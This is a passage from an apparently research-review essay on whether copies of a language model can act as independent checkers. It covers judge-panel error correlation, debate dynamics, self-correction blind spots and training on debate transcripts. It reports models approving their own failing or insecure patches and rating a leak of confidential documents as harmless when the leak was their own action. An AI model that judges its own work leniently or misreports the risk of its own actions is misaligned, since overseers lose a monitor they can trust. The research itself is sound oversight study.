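Ji's experiment is a more direct test of whether a model can check itself when prompted to. Three sessions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat received the same claim and evidence, and judged whether the evidence supported the claim. Their prompts described three different roles: a skeptic, who looks for contradictions and missing support; an advocate, who accepts paraphrase and direct inference; and a domain expert, who checks that the evidence covers every part of the claim. Each session first gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could change its verdict. Ji ran each of the 1,950 examples, drawn from six datasets, in all six speaking orders.

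| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
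| Composed (four WiCE claims joined) | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| All datasets pooled | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.858 |

The advocate's and the expert's errors were so highly correlated that the two acted almost as one judge. The skeptic was different enough to be useful on WiCE and SciFact, where its errors were much less correlated with the advocate's. The three pooled correlations average about 0.67, which makes the panel equivalent to roughly 1.3 independent votes.

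The 0.983 in the table may have little to do with missed faults, though it looks alarming. An example in the Composed set counts as supported only if all four of its claims are, and the panel recognised just 3.8% of the supported examples. Nearly all its errors were therefore failures to recognise support, and three very strict judges could hardly avoid sharing them. Such a panel lets few faults through but is useless for approving good work.

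Fixed rules then combined the three verdicts in a way that lost some of the benefit of the skeptic's independence. Any two matching votes decided the outcome, so the skeptic's veto applied only when no two sessions agreed. On WiCE, where the skeptic's errors were most independent, the advocate and the expert tended to fail together and could outvote the skeptic whenever they did. Applying the veto first would have required no extra computation, but it would also have let through the skeptic's false alarms.

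Could better prompts have separated the roles further? Ji had an automatic optimiser rewrite them, and compared seven rewritten versions with the original on 120 new examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. It fixed seven examples, and in all seven the original panel had abstained. No other version solved anything that the best one didn't, and 49 of the 120 examples stayed wrong under every version. So the rewriting mostly changed how readily the panel committed to a verdict. (Again, 40 of those 49 were supported claims that the panel rejected, so at most nine were unsupported claims that it accepted.)

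Ji reports one correlation for each pair and doesn't separate the verdicts given before the exchange from those given after it. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the judges reading the same arguments rather than from sharing weights. The study also can't show whether the panel beats a single judge, because its single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini.

Other results also suggest that changing the instructions does little to make judges more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. It measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and concluded that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family. Kohli found that rewording the prompt for all nine judges left their average correlation almost unchanged, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.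 Kohli changed the wording for every judge at once, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from giving each judge a different job.

Choi and colleagues told copies of one model to act as different professionals, including a mathematician, a lawyer, a programmer and a doctor. When the copies voted on school mathematics problems, those with personas scored 93.7% and identical copies scored 94.0%. On professional medicine, the personas scored 82.4% and identical copies 79.4%, a difference of eight questions out of 272. Assigning roles can therefore help, but telling a model to be a doctor doesn't give it medical knowledge it lacks.

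### Why exchanging answers may not help

Most of the evidence on exchange comes from cooperative debate. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of debate does not change the expected belief in the right answer. The belief is then a martingale, a quantity that moves at random but whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves this way, since playing more rounds doesn't make the gambler richer on average.

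In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. If the right answer has weight 3 and the weights add up to 5, the agent gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

Suppose five identical agents all read one another's answers. On average, three of the five are right, so the expected weight of the right answer rises from 3 to 6 while the total weight rises from 5 to 10. The expected belief in the right answer therefore stays at 3/5. A single round can raise the belief to 8/10 if all five agents are right, or lower it to 4/10 if only one is, but the changes average to zero over all possible rounds.

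In general, if an agent's belief is p, its weights add up to S, and it reads N answers from agents with the same belief, the expected new belief is

(S·p + N·p) / (S + N) = p.

The theorem is about the agents' average belief, but the same model also predicts that the agents become more alike. They all add the same counts to their weights, so chance in each round raises or lowers their accuracy together. Expected accuracy stays the same while failures become correlated, which is worse for checking than a debate that has no effect.

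The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another and when agents read nobody else, but it may not hold in other arrangements. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the two at the ends read only the one in the middle. If only one of the end agents is right in the first round, the beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief of 0.4 is then slightly above the average of 0.383, so it will tend to fall in the next round.

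A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. A message proving that step 14 fails for n = 3 adds 1 to the weight of its answer, and so does a message that repeats the mistake. The model therefore leaves out the effect of pointing out an error, which is a checker's job. The theorem shows that pooling answers doesn't tend to improve them, which is a useful warning about cooperative debate, but it can't show that criticism is worthless. It also doesn't cover the 2018 game.

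The experiments partly fit the theory. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the average agent's accuracy on professional medicine was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% instead of staying flat. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, none of the standard versions of debate tested matched a simple vote on the first answers. The best reached 73.8% with Qwen, against 76.9% for the vote. A modified version, in which agents kept any right answer they gave, beat the vote by a wide margin, but it only works if someone already knows the right answers.

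Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) also found losses from debate in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored about four points lower on each of three benchmarks when they debated than when they only voted, while the scores of three copies of GPT-4o mini changed by less than one point in either direction. In most groups, agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but this did not make them noticeably better at keeping their right answers. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of what training with a real reward would do.

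### Ways around the martingale

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replied with two changes to the protocol, one of which makes the starting answers more diverse. The system samples ten answers and keeps five, chosen to include as many different ones as possible. The answers vary little without this selection. An ordinary set of five from Qwen2.5-7B contained 1.45 distinct answers on average, and the selection raised this to 1.61. The share of debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91%.

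This leaves the martingale intact. It improves the answers the agents start with but doesn't change how they use them, and part of the gain comes from drawing twice as many samples. The proof also assumes that starting with more distinct answers never lowers the chance of ending on the right one.

The other change is to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and to give confident answers more weight. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round (a submartingale). Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents to report their confidence accurately and to consider other agents' confidence.

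With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% on school mathematics, against 90.8% for a majority vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 36.1%, against 33.5% for the vote. The gains are modest, and the part that breaks the martingale required training, since using separate copies was not enough to break it.

Newer models may depart from the martingale without such help. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the theorem predicts, but with the more recent Qwen3-4B, debate kept an advantage over voting under the same protocol. The gains were larger when the first proposals more often included a right answer, which supports Zhu and colleagues' view of diversity. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can also create an upward drift by improving each agent's private critique of what it reads. According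 to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. The two theorems are compatible because whether exchange helps depends on whether agents respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, and the martingale model assumes that they don't.

### Agreement on wrong answers

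Measuring accuracy alone can miss how exchanging responses affects the copies' independence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of exchange by comparing debate with a condition called reflection. In both, three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers for three rounds. In debate each copy saw the others' responses, while in reflection it saw only its own. The copies had the same number of chances to revise in both conditions, so any difference must come from reading the other copies' responses. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, all fairly small.

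For Qwen and Gemma, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers. The gain for Llama could be due to chance. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection: 9.8% of questions versus 6.6% for Qwen, and 19.2% versus 11.8% for Llama. For Gemma the difference was 3.6 points. A judge who treats unanimity as a sign of safety would get no warning in these cases, because no copy dissents.

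Debates that ended in a wrong consensus often began with a wrong majority. When the majority's first answer was wrong, all three copies ended up agreeing on it in 76% of cases, for both Qwen and Llama. Copies that never communicated all agreed on it in 54% of cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

The copies' effective number of votes was also lower after debate. On all questions with a reference answer, three copies were worth between 1.27 and 1.62 votes after three rounds of reflection, but only 1.07 after three rounds of debate, for all three models. These values correspond to correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 after reflection and about 0.90 after debate.

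The gap also appeared on questions where the first answers differed, so easy questions that everyone gets right can't alone explain it. After twelve rounds of debate on the questions with differing first answers, three copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection.

The copies responded to each other's reasoning as well as their answers, whereas the martingale model assumes they only count answers. When Batra and colleagues removed the final answer from another copy's message and left its reasoning, the message moved Qwen about twice as far as the bare answer did. However, reasoning can persuade without being right. When a Qwen copy changed its answer during debate, the new answer could be read from the model 65% of the time before it had written any reasoning, compared with 22% in reflection. It may therefore have written much of its reasoning to support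 a choice it had already made.

### How much checking a copy provides

The reflection results give the best estimate of how much a plain copy helps as a checker, because those copies had the same instructions, never saw one another's work, and differed only through sampling. If each copy fails on 20% of items, an error correlation between 0.43 and 0.68 means that a second copy is right on between 26% and 46% of the items the first gets wrong. That share would be 80% if their errors were independent, and it is about 8% at the correlation of 0.90 that three rounds of debate produced.

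Even 26% to 46% is a generous estimate of the share of faults that a judge would learn about. When two copies disagree, the judge knows that something is wrong but not which copy to believe, so somebody still has to find the faulty step. But a copy told to look for flaws might do better than one that answers the same question again. On WiCE, the correlation between Ji's skeptic and the advocate was only 0.288. With the same 20% failure rate, the skeptic would be right in 57% of the cases where the advocate fails.

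Sampling therefore seems to supply most of the independence, a hostile role adds some on certain tasks, and ordinary exchange between copies removes most of it. Copies of a model do share a large part of their errors, as the blind-spot argument holds, but the overlap is far from complete, so the simulation argument can't rest on there being no independence to lose. That independence is mostly in the verdicts the copies give before they read each other's answers. A developer who distils only the final consensus of a cooperative debate starts from answers in which three copies provide little more independent evidence than one.

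## Whether a model catches errors in its own output

The correlations measured so far come mostly from copies that answer the same question or judge the same claim, so they include errors any model would make as well as errors peculiar to one. A cleaner test keeps the weights fixed and changes only who made the error, or who appears to have made it. If a model misses its own errors even in a new session with no author named, that supports the blind-spot argument. If it misses them only in its own half of a conversation, a new session would be enough to fix the problem.

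### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the second case, the model continued from the error as if it had just written it. In the simplest example, the question was 1 + 1 and the answer given was 3. The model corrected this answer when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

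The blind-spot rate compares the two conditions. Let P_user be the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in the user's message, and P_own the share when the same error is in its own reply. Then

blind-spot rate = 1 − P_own / P_user.

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own reply has a rate of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The rate is zero if the error's position makes no difference, and negative if the model does better with errors in its own reply. Dividing by P_user, which is 80% here, adjusts for errors that the model couldn't correct in either position.

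The main test covered 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. It used 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted an error, and 448 harder solutions containing real mistakes by language models. The average blind-spot rate was 64.5%. Among commercial models, the rate was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

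These rates don't estimate how often a model misses its own errors in normal use, because the models didn't make the errors themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, since a model that misses an error in both places may lack the knowledge or may have failed to use it. The result also suggests, roughly, that a developer would gain little on these errors by presenting them to the model as someone else's.

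### What one added word does

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply and let the model continue. This reduced the blind-spot rate by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors but hadn't started checking for them.

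The likely reason is that ordinary training examples rarely show anyone reconsidering an answer. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in datasets used to fine-tune language models. The typical example in the datasets for ordinary chat models contained none. The medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections of traces from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these traces cut its blind-spot rate by 76%. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, but the rate also fell on the mathematical tests, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematics.

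Qwen3-32B can run the same weights in a thinking mode, which reasons at length, or a non-thinking mode, which doesn't. With an error already in its reply, the model reached the right answer 4.5% of the time in non-thinking mode and 89.4% of the time in thinking mode. Adding "Wait" in non-thinking mode raised the figure to 79.3%. A distilled model's weights could likewise contain the ability to check its output, but the model might rarely use it because its usual way of answering doesn't trigger it.

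A model can learn to correct itself from another model's output. DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the resulting models' blind-spot rates were on average 84.1% lower than those of the models they started from. However, the traces recorded one model's reasoning rather than an exchange between a maker and a checker, and the fine-tuned models still write out their corrections.

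Every item in the experiment on "Wait" contained an error, so it can't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. A checker that doubts everything would also score well on these items.

Tsui also looked for a mechanism inside two small models. He recorded the activations at the last word of an error when it was in the model's own reply and when it was in the user's message, then averaged the difference. Subtracting that average while a model processed an error in its own reply made it correct more errors, whereas a random change of the same size generally had little effect. Prompting the model with "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work by a different mechanism. Whether a model corrects an error apparently depends both on whose turn the error appears in and on whether anything prompts the model to check again.

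### Asking a model to rate its own work

In these tests nobody asked the model to check anything, whereas a checker in an oversight protocol has explicit instructions to look for faults. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a direct request solves the problem. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate code changes (patches) and other actions, and compared three formats:

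- **Fresh session.** The patch appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. Automated tests determined which patches worked. The chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one (the AUROC) was 0.99 in a fresh session. When the patch appeared as GPT-5's own work, this fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose most for failing patches, the ones a checker needs to reject.

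Some of the effects on safety judgements were larger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh session, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

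Telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, and it was strongest when the model actually had. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats when it rated GPT-5's patches.

This is why tests on fixed, pre-written examples understate the bias. A developer choosing a checker would typically collect one set of patches and show it to every candidate. Most of those patches come from people or other models, so a checker in the previous-turn format looks as good as one in a fresh session. The developer might then choose the previous-turn format because it saves compute by letting the model reuse its stored calculations for the conversation. In deployment the checker rates its own patches, and it lets through more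 bad ones than the developer expected from the test.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about reasoning. Tsui counted how often a model recovered from an error that came from elsewhere, and found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. Khullar and colleagues looked at a model's verdict on finished work, usually its own, and found no consistent reduction in bias when they varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned. Training a model to reason may teach it to start checking without making its verdicts stricter. The rating tests were short and simple, so it's unclear how large the bias would be in the long tasks that agents now carry out.

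### When the model repeats its mistake

A fresh session removes most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. But the six medical models that Jin and colleagues tested still accepted their own errors more readily than each other's in fresh sessions. Each model judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the six models, for a total of 122,364 judgements.

The adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone came from a regression. For judge i and a wrong answer from model j, it has roughly the form

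log-odds of acceptance = v_i + g_j + s_i × [i = j] + other terms.

Here v_i is judge i's general leniency, and g_j is how easily judges in general accept model j's errors. The bracket equals 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so s_i is the judge's extra leniency toward its own errors. The other terms account for differences between datasets, questions and individual answers, and for a judge finding a particular question harder than other judges do.

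The odds ratio for each judge is e raised to the power s_i, and the six ratios range from 2.32 to 8.53. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers by other models, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It would accept about 78% of its own wrong answers at the lowest ratio and about 93% at the highest.

The models may prefer their own answers, right or wrong. In a follow-up, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The last two columns of the table show how much more often, in percentage points, a model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

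| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

The extra acceptance averages 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for right ones. A general preference for their own answers could therefore account for more than half of the models' extra acceptance of their own errors. The remaining difference of 7.1 points is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but it varies a lot between models and is clearly above zero for only three. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio, but it favours its right answers about as much as its wrong ones.

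A model may accept its own answers more often because it believes them, rather than because it favours its own work. If it thinks a scan shows a fracture, it will accept "fracture" from anyone and reject other answers. This would explain why the preference appears for right answers as well as wrong ones. It also fits the earlier finding that the models usually repeated their error when they solved the problem again without seeing the answer. In a separate check of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were right.

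Jin and colleagues do not settle what causes the result, but calling it self-favouring seems too strong to me, because a model repeating its mistake would produce most of the effect.

How often a model catches errors also depends on the task. In a comparison of five models, judges accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images.

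### Models that judge their own work well

Some strong models check their own proofs reasonably well. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent problems, mostly from mathematical olympiads. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Each of the three models then marked the same steps, including those it had written.

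GPT-5 and Gemini were better at recognising a correct step when they had written it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, perhaps because a model's own style of argument is easier for it to follow. This reduces false alarms, which waste the judge's time, but Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in anyone else's. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so they may just have been hard to find. GPT-5, the best checker of the three, did not show the same weakness on its own errors.

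Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, a model judged more of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison sets a low bar, because a checker that passes every step agrees with the experts on all the correct steps and so matches the solving score without finding a single error. To score higher, a checker must catch more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it rejects, which these models usually did.

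The evidence from audio is less encouraging. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models look for errors in 3,872 pieces of reasoning about sound recordings. Six of the models had also written the reasoning. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B judged their own reasoning better than other models' reasoning, but the other four judged their own worse. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, which were the best open models at finding errors overall.

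This comparison doesn't adjust for how hard each model's errors are to find, so it doesn't establish the worrying conclusion that better checkers have a larger blind spot for their own errors. Pandit and colleagues found that errors by the weakest of their three models were the easiest to catch. A strong model's own errors may therefore be subtler than those it meets in other models' work, and it would catch fewer of them even if it checked every model's work in the same way. A regression like the one for the medical models could separate the effect of a blind spot from that of harder errors.

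### When recognising an error isn't enough

Many systems ask a model to find the fault in a draft and then write a better version. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that a wrong draft can keep misleading a model even after the model has rejected it. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with and without a wrong draft in the prompt, and told the models to verify the draft before solving the problem. Including the draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

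The size of the drop varied widely between models. On hard problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. GPT-5 lost six points on another competition, but each set contains only 10 to 21 problems, so small differences mean little.

A model that missed the error would naturally repeat it, so Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was wrong. Accuracy still fell on most tasks. They then looked only at attempts where the model itself had said the draft was incorrect. On these, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its usual accuracy.

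In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, models carried over some of the structure of wrong drafts. Each attempt forms a tree of operations, and the distance between two attempts is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Attempts made with a wrong draft in view were closer to that draft than attempts made from scratch, even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. Similarly, a model that finds the division by zero in step 14 of the broken proof might add a separate case for n = 3 but keep the vague "for n large enough" from step 9.

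This probably has little to do with models being lenient toward their own output, because the drafts came from the three strongest open models on each task, and most of the tested models were therefore reading another model's draft. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found an error. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025, and it became worse at using correct drafts.

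### Three causes of a missed error

A model can pass its own error for at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

**Missing knowledge** means that the model hasn't learned what makes the step wrong, or treats it as correct with high confidence, so it would accept the same step in a stranger's proof. A model that has never learned to check whether a divisor could be zero will miss the problem in step 14 in any session, whoever is named as the author. This seems to be the main cause of missed errors in the medical tests, and it may explain many of the natural errors that Tsui's models missed even in a user's message.

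**Anchoring** means that the model could find the error on a fresh reading, but the text in front of it pulls it towards the same conclusion, whoever wrote that text. For example, the maker's note that small cases are routine could mislead any checker that reads it. Contextual drag is a form of anchoring that persists after the model has found the error.

**Leniency towards oneself** means that the model judges the same text less strictly, or never examines it, because the text is presented as its own work. The clearest example is the difference in GPT-5's ratings between a fresh session and its own turn. Tsui's blind spot also belongs here, but the test can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of continuing a reply rather than answering a message.

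A developer could tell these causes apart by showing a model the same error in three ways: as its own earlier reply, in a fresh session with the maker's notes, and in a fresh session with only the finished work. If the model catches the error only in the last case, that suggests it was anchoring on the notes. If it catches the error in both fresh sessions but not in its own reply, leniency is the likelier cause. If it misses the error every time, it probably lacks the knowledge to catch it, though the finished work can also anchor the model.

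### How far this applies to current models

Most of these results are about models that are no longer current. Tsui tested mainly models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest model in the self-attribution tests is GPT-5, from August 2025. The medical and audio studies include small versions of Gemma 4, from 2026. The newest large commercial models in any of the six studies are from the Gemini 3 family, released in late 2025.

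Some of the problems may have shrunk since then. Reasoning models have little of Tsui's blind spot, and wrong drafts barely affected the strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested. But GPT-5, a strong reasoning model, still rated its own failing patches too highly, so better reasoning doesn't obviously remove leniency.

None of the six studies measured leniency in the large commercial models released in 2026, so how much remains in those models is unknown. Finding that such a model prefers its own work wouldn't be enough to show leniency, because the model might instead lack the knowledge to tell why another piece of work is better.

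### Which causes merging makes worse

If the maker and checker share weights but work in separate sessions, leniency mostly disappears and only the finished work can anchor the checker. Missing knowledge remains a problem because both roles have the same gaps.

Putting both roles into one conversation brings leniency back and makes anchoring worse, because the checker reads the maker's notes and failed attempts, and the work appears as its own. Errors can also build up if the model uses its verdicts to revise its answers. When Jin and colleagues ran their medical models through five rounds of answering and self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the models kept approving wrong answers and sometimes abandoned correct ones.

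When the same model writes and checks a proof in separate sessions, merging the two roles doesn't create new gaps in its knowledge. A separate copy would also miss a wrong step that the model can't recognise. Merging does the most harm when the model would recognise the error in someone else's proof, because a separate session could have caught it.

A fully distilled model may have no checking stage. In that case it writes an answer without being asked to check it, much like Tsui's models before the word "Wait" is added. Whether it looks for errors then depends on whether its training examples showed errors being found and corrected or only the finished answers.

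## What a model learns from transcripts of debate and critique

A model that trains on debate transcripts can become more accurate without getting better at checking. It may learn which answers the debates reached, or what good solutions to a certain kind of problem usually look like. To learn to check, it needs examples in which someone finds a fault, and a training signal that favours finding it. Most published methods choose and score transcripts by their final answers, so finding a fault counts only when it changes the answer.

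### How AgentArk turns debates into training data

The most detailed attempt so far is AgentArk, in which Luo and colleagues distilled cooperative debate among five copies of a teacher model into single models. The copies of the teacher, such as Qwen3-32B, debate for up to three rounds, and a sixth agent summarises the final answer. A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks each copy's final answer against the known correct answer, but doesn't check the reasoning. The student trains only on written reasoning ("traces") that led to the correct answer, with preference given to traces containing a corrected mistake.

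Luo and colleagues tried three training methods. In the simplest, the student imitates traces. For a question x, a trace r and the right answer y, training raises

log p(r | x) + log p(y | r, x),

which is the log-probability that the student would write this reasoning followed by this answer. Every word of the trace counts equally, so a sentence that exposes a mistake has no more influence than one that adds two numbers.

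Another method uses Qwen2.5-72B to select up to three traces per question that reach the answer in different ways, then gives them to the student. It discards questions that fewer than two copies answered correctly.

The most elaborate method is reinforcement learning with a step-scoring model (a "process reward model"), which starts out with the student's own weights. It learns to score the steps of a chosen trace above steps from other copies' traces. Luo and colleagues say this favours steps that are consistent with the debate's consensus. The student then writes several solutions to each question, and training makes solution i more or less likely according to its advantage,

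A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where R_i is the solution's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group.

Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6, so training favours the first two and discourages the others. If all four contain the same unjustified division and the scorer deducts 0.2 from each, the mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. This method therefore can't discourage a mistake that the student makes in every attempt, even if the scorer detects it.

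The average gain of 4.8% left the students slightly behind the full debate, but gains varied widely. Accuracy rose by an average of 4% to 6% on tests that resembled the training data, but only by 1% to 3% on others. In one setup, Qwen3-32B was the teacher and the training data were school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of Gemma-7B, an older model, from 51.1% to 63.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 88.2% to 89.1%, but fell to 86.7% when trained only to imitate traces.

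The traces do teach something that the answers alone don't. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the right answers without any reasoning lowered its score to 81.4%.

It is less clear that the debate itself helps. In a comparison on GSM8K, a model that learned from its own solutions, without debate, gained 0.99 points, while the reinforcement learning method gained 1.62. Luo and colleagues also report that students improved when the traces came from independent samples, generated without access to one another. Those traces contain no criticism of another copy's work, so students can't have learned criticism from them.

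### High scores for self-checking

Luo and colleagues also asked a grader model, InternLM-2.5-20b, to score the reasoning of the trained models.

| Quality of reasoning | Before training | Imitating traces | Imitating diverse traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the problem into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| Checking intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
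| Locating errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Coherence | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |

The paper's text reports that reinforcement learning scored highest on every measure, but its table shows imitation of diverse traces ahead on locating errors and on breaking problems into steps. Imitation was therefore at least as good at locating errors, the measure closest to a checker's job. It also used less compute, taking about 8 hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter student, while reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on eight.

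These scores measure how the reasoning reads. None of the tests gave a student a faulty solution and counted how often it found the fault. A model can raise its score for checking by writing "this is correct" after each step, even if it would never point out an error.

The paper's example shows how this could happen. Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. All five debaters get a total of 27 on the first attempt, and most add a statement that they have verified or confirmed the steps. After training, the student also gets 27 and ends with a statement that its reasoning is correct. Before training, the single model had also reached 27, but it kept treating the result as a possible mistake because it had, for no clear reason, taken 24 as the expected answer.

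In this case, training removed a pointless doubt. That improves accuracy, and it is a reasonable thing to learn from a debate in which everyone was right. But when everyone is wrong, a checker needs to do the opposite and raise doubts. The scores for locating errors did rise, so some students may have learned more than to drop their doubts, but finding out would require a test with real errors.

### Does arguing with oneself help?

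AgentArk's experiments do not show whether it matters that the training text is an argument. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, tested this with two sets of examples for the same problems, both with correct answers. Several characters discussed the problem in one set, while a single voice reasoned through it in the other. The researchers fine-tuned small models on one set or the other, then trained them with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

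The models first trained on conversations learned faster. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 38% of puzzles if it had first been trained on conversations and 28% if it had been trained on monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model without either kind of training eventually caught up. It was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, but its output also began to include questions to itself and conflicting views.

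This is good evidence for the hope behind the simulation argument, that one model can learn to argue with itself and benefit. The problems and answers were the same in both conditions, so the advantage must come from how the reasoning was written. Still, conversations differ from monologues in more than their disagreements. They may include more approaches, more questions, or more frequent checks on whether an attempt has worked.

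Countdown also makes checking unusually easy. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player can try (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 and see that it works, while an attempt that comes to 31 has obviously failed. Someone writing the forty-step proof gets no comparable signal that step 14 breaks down when n is 3.

Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of separate features, and picked a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model's solutions also contained more self-questioning, more shifts between approaches, and about six more explicit checks each.

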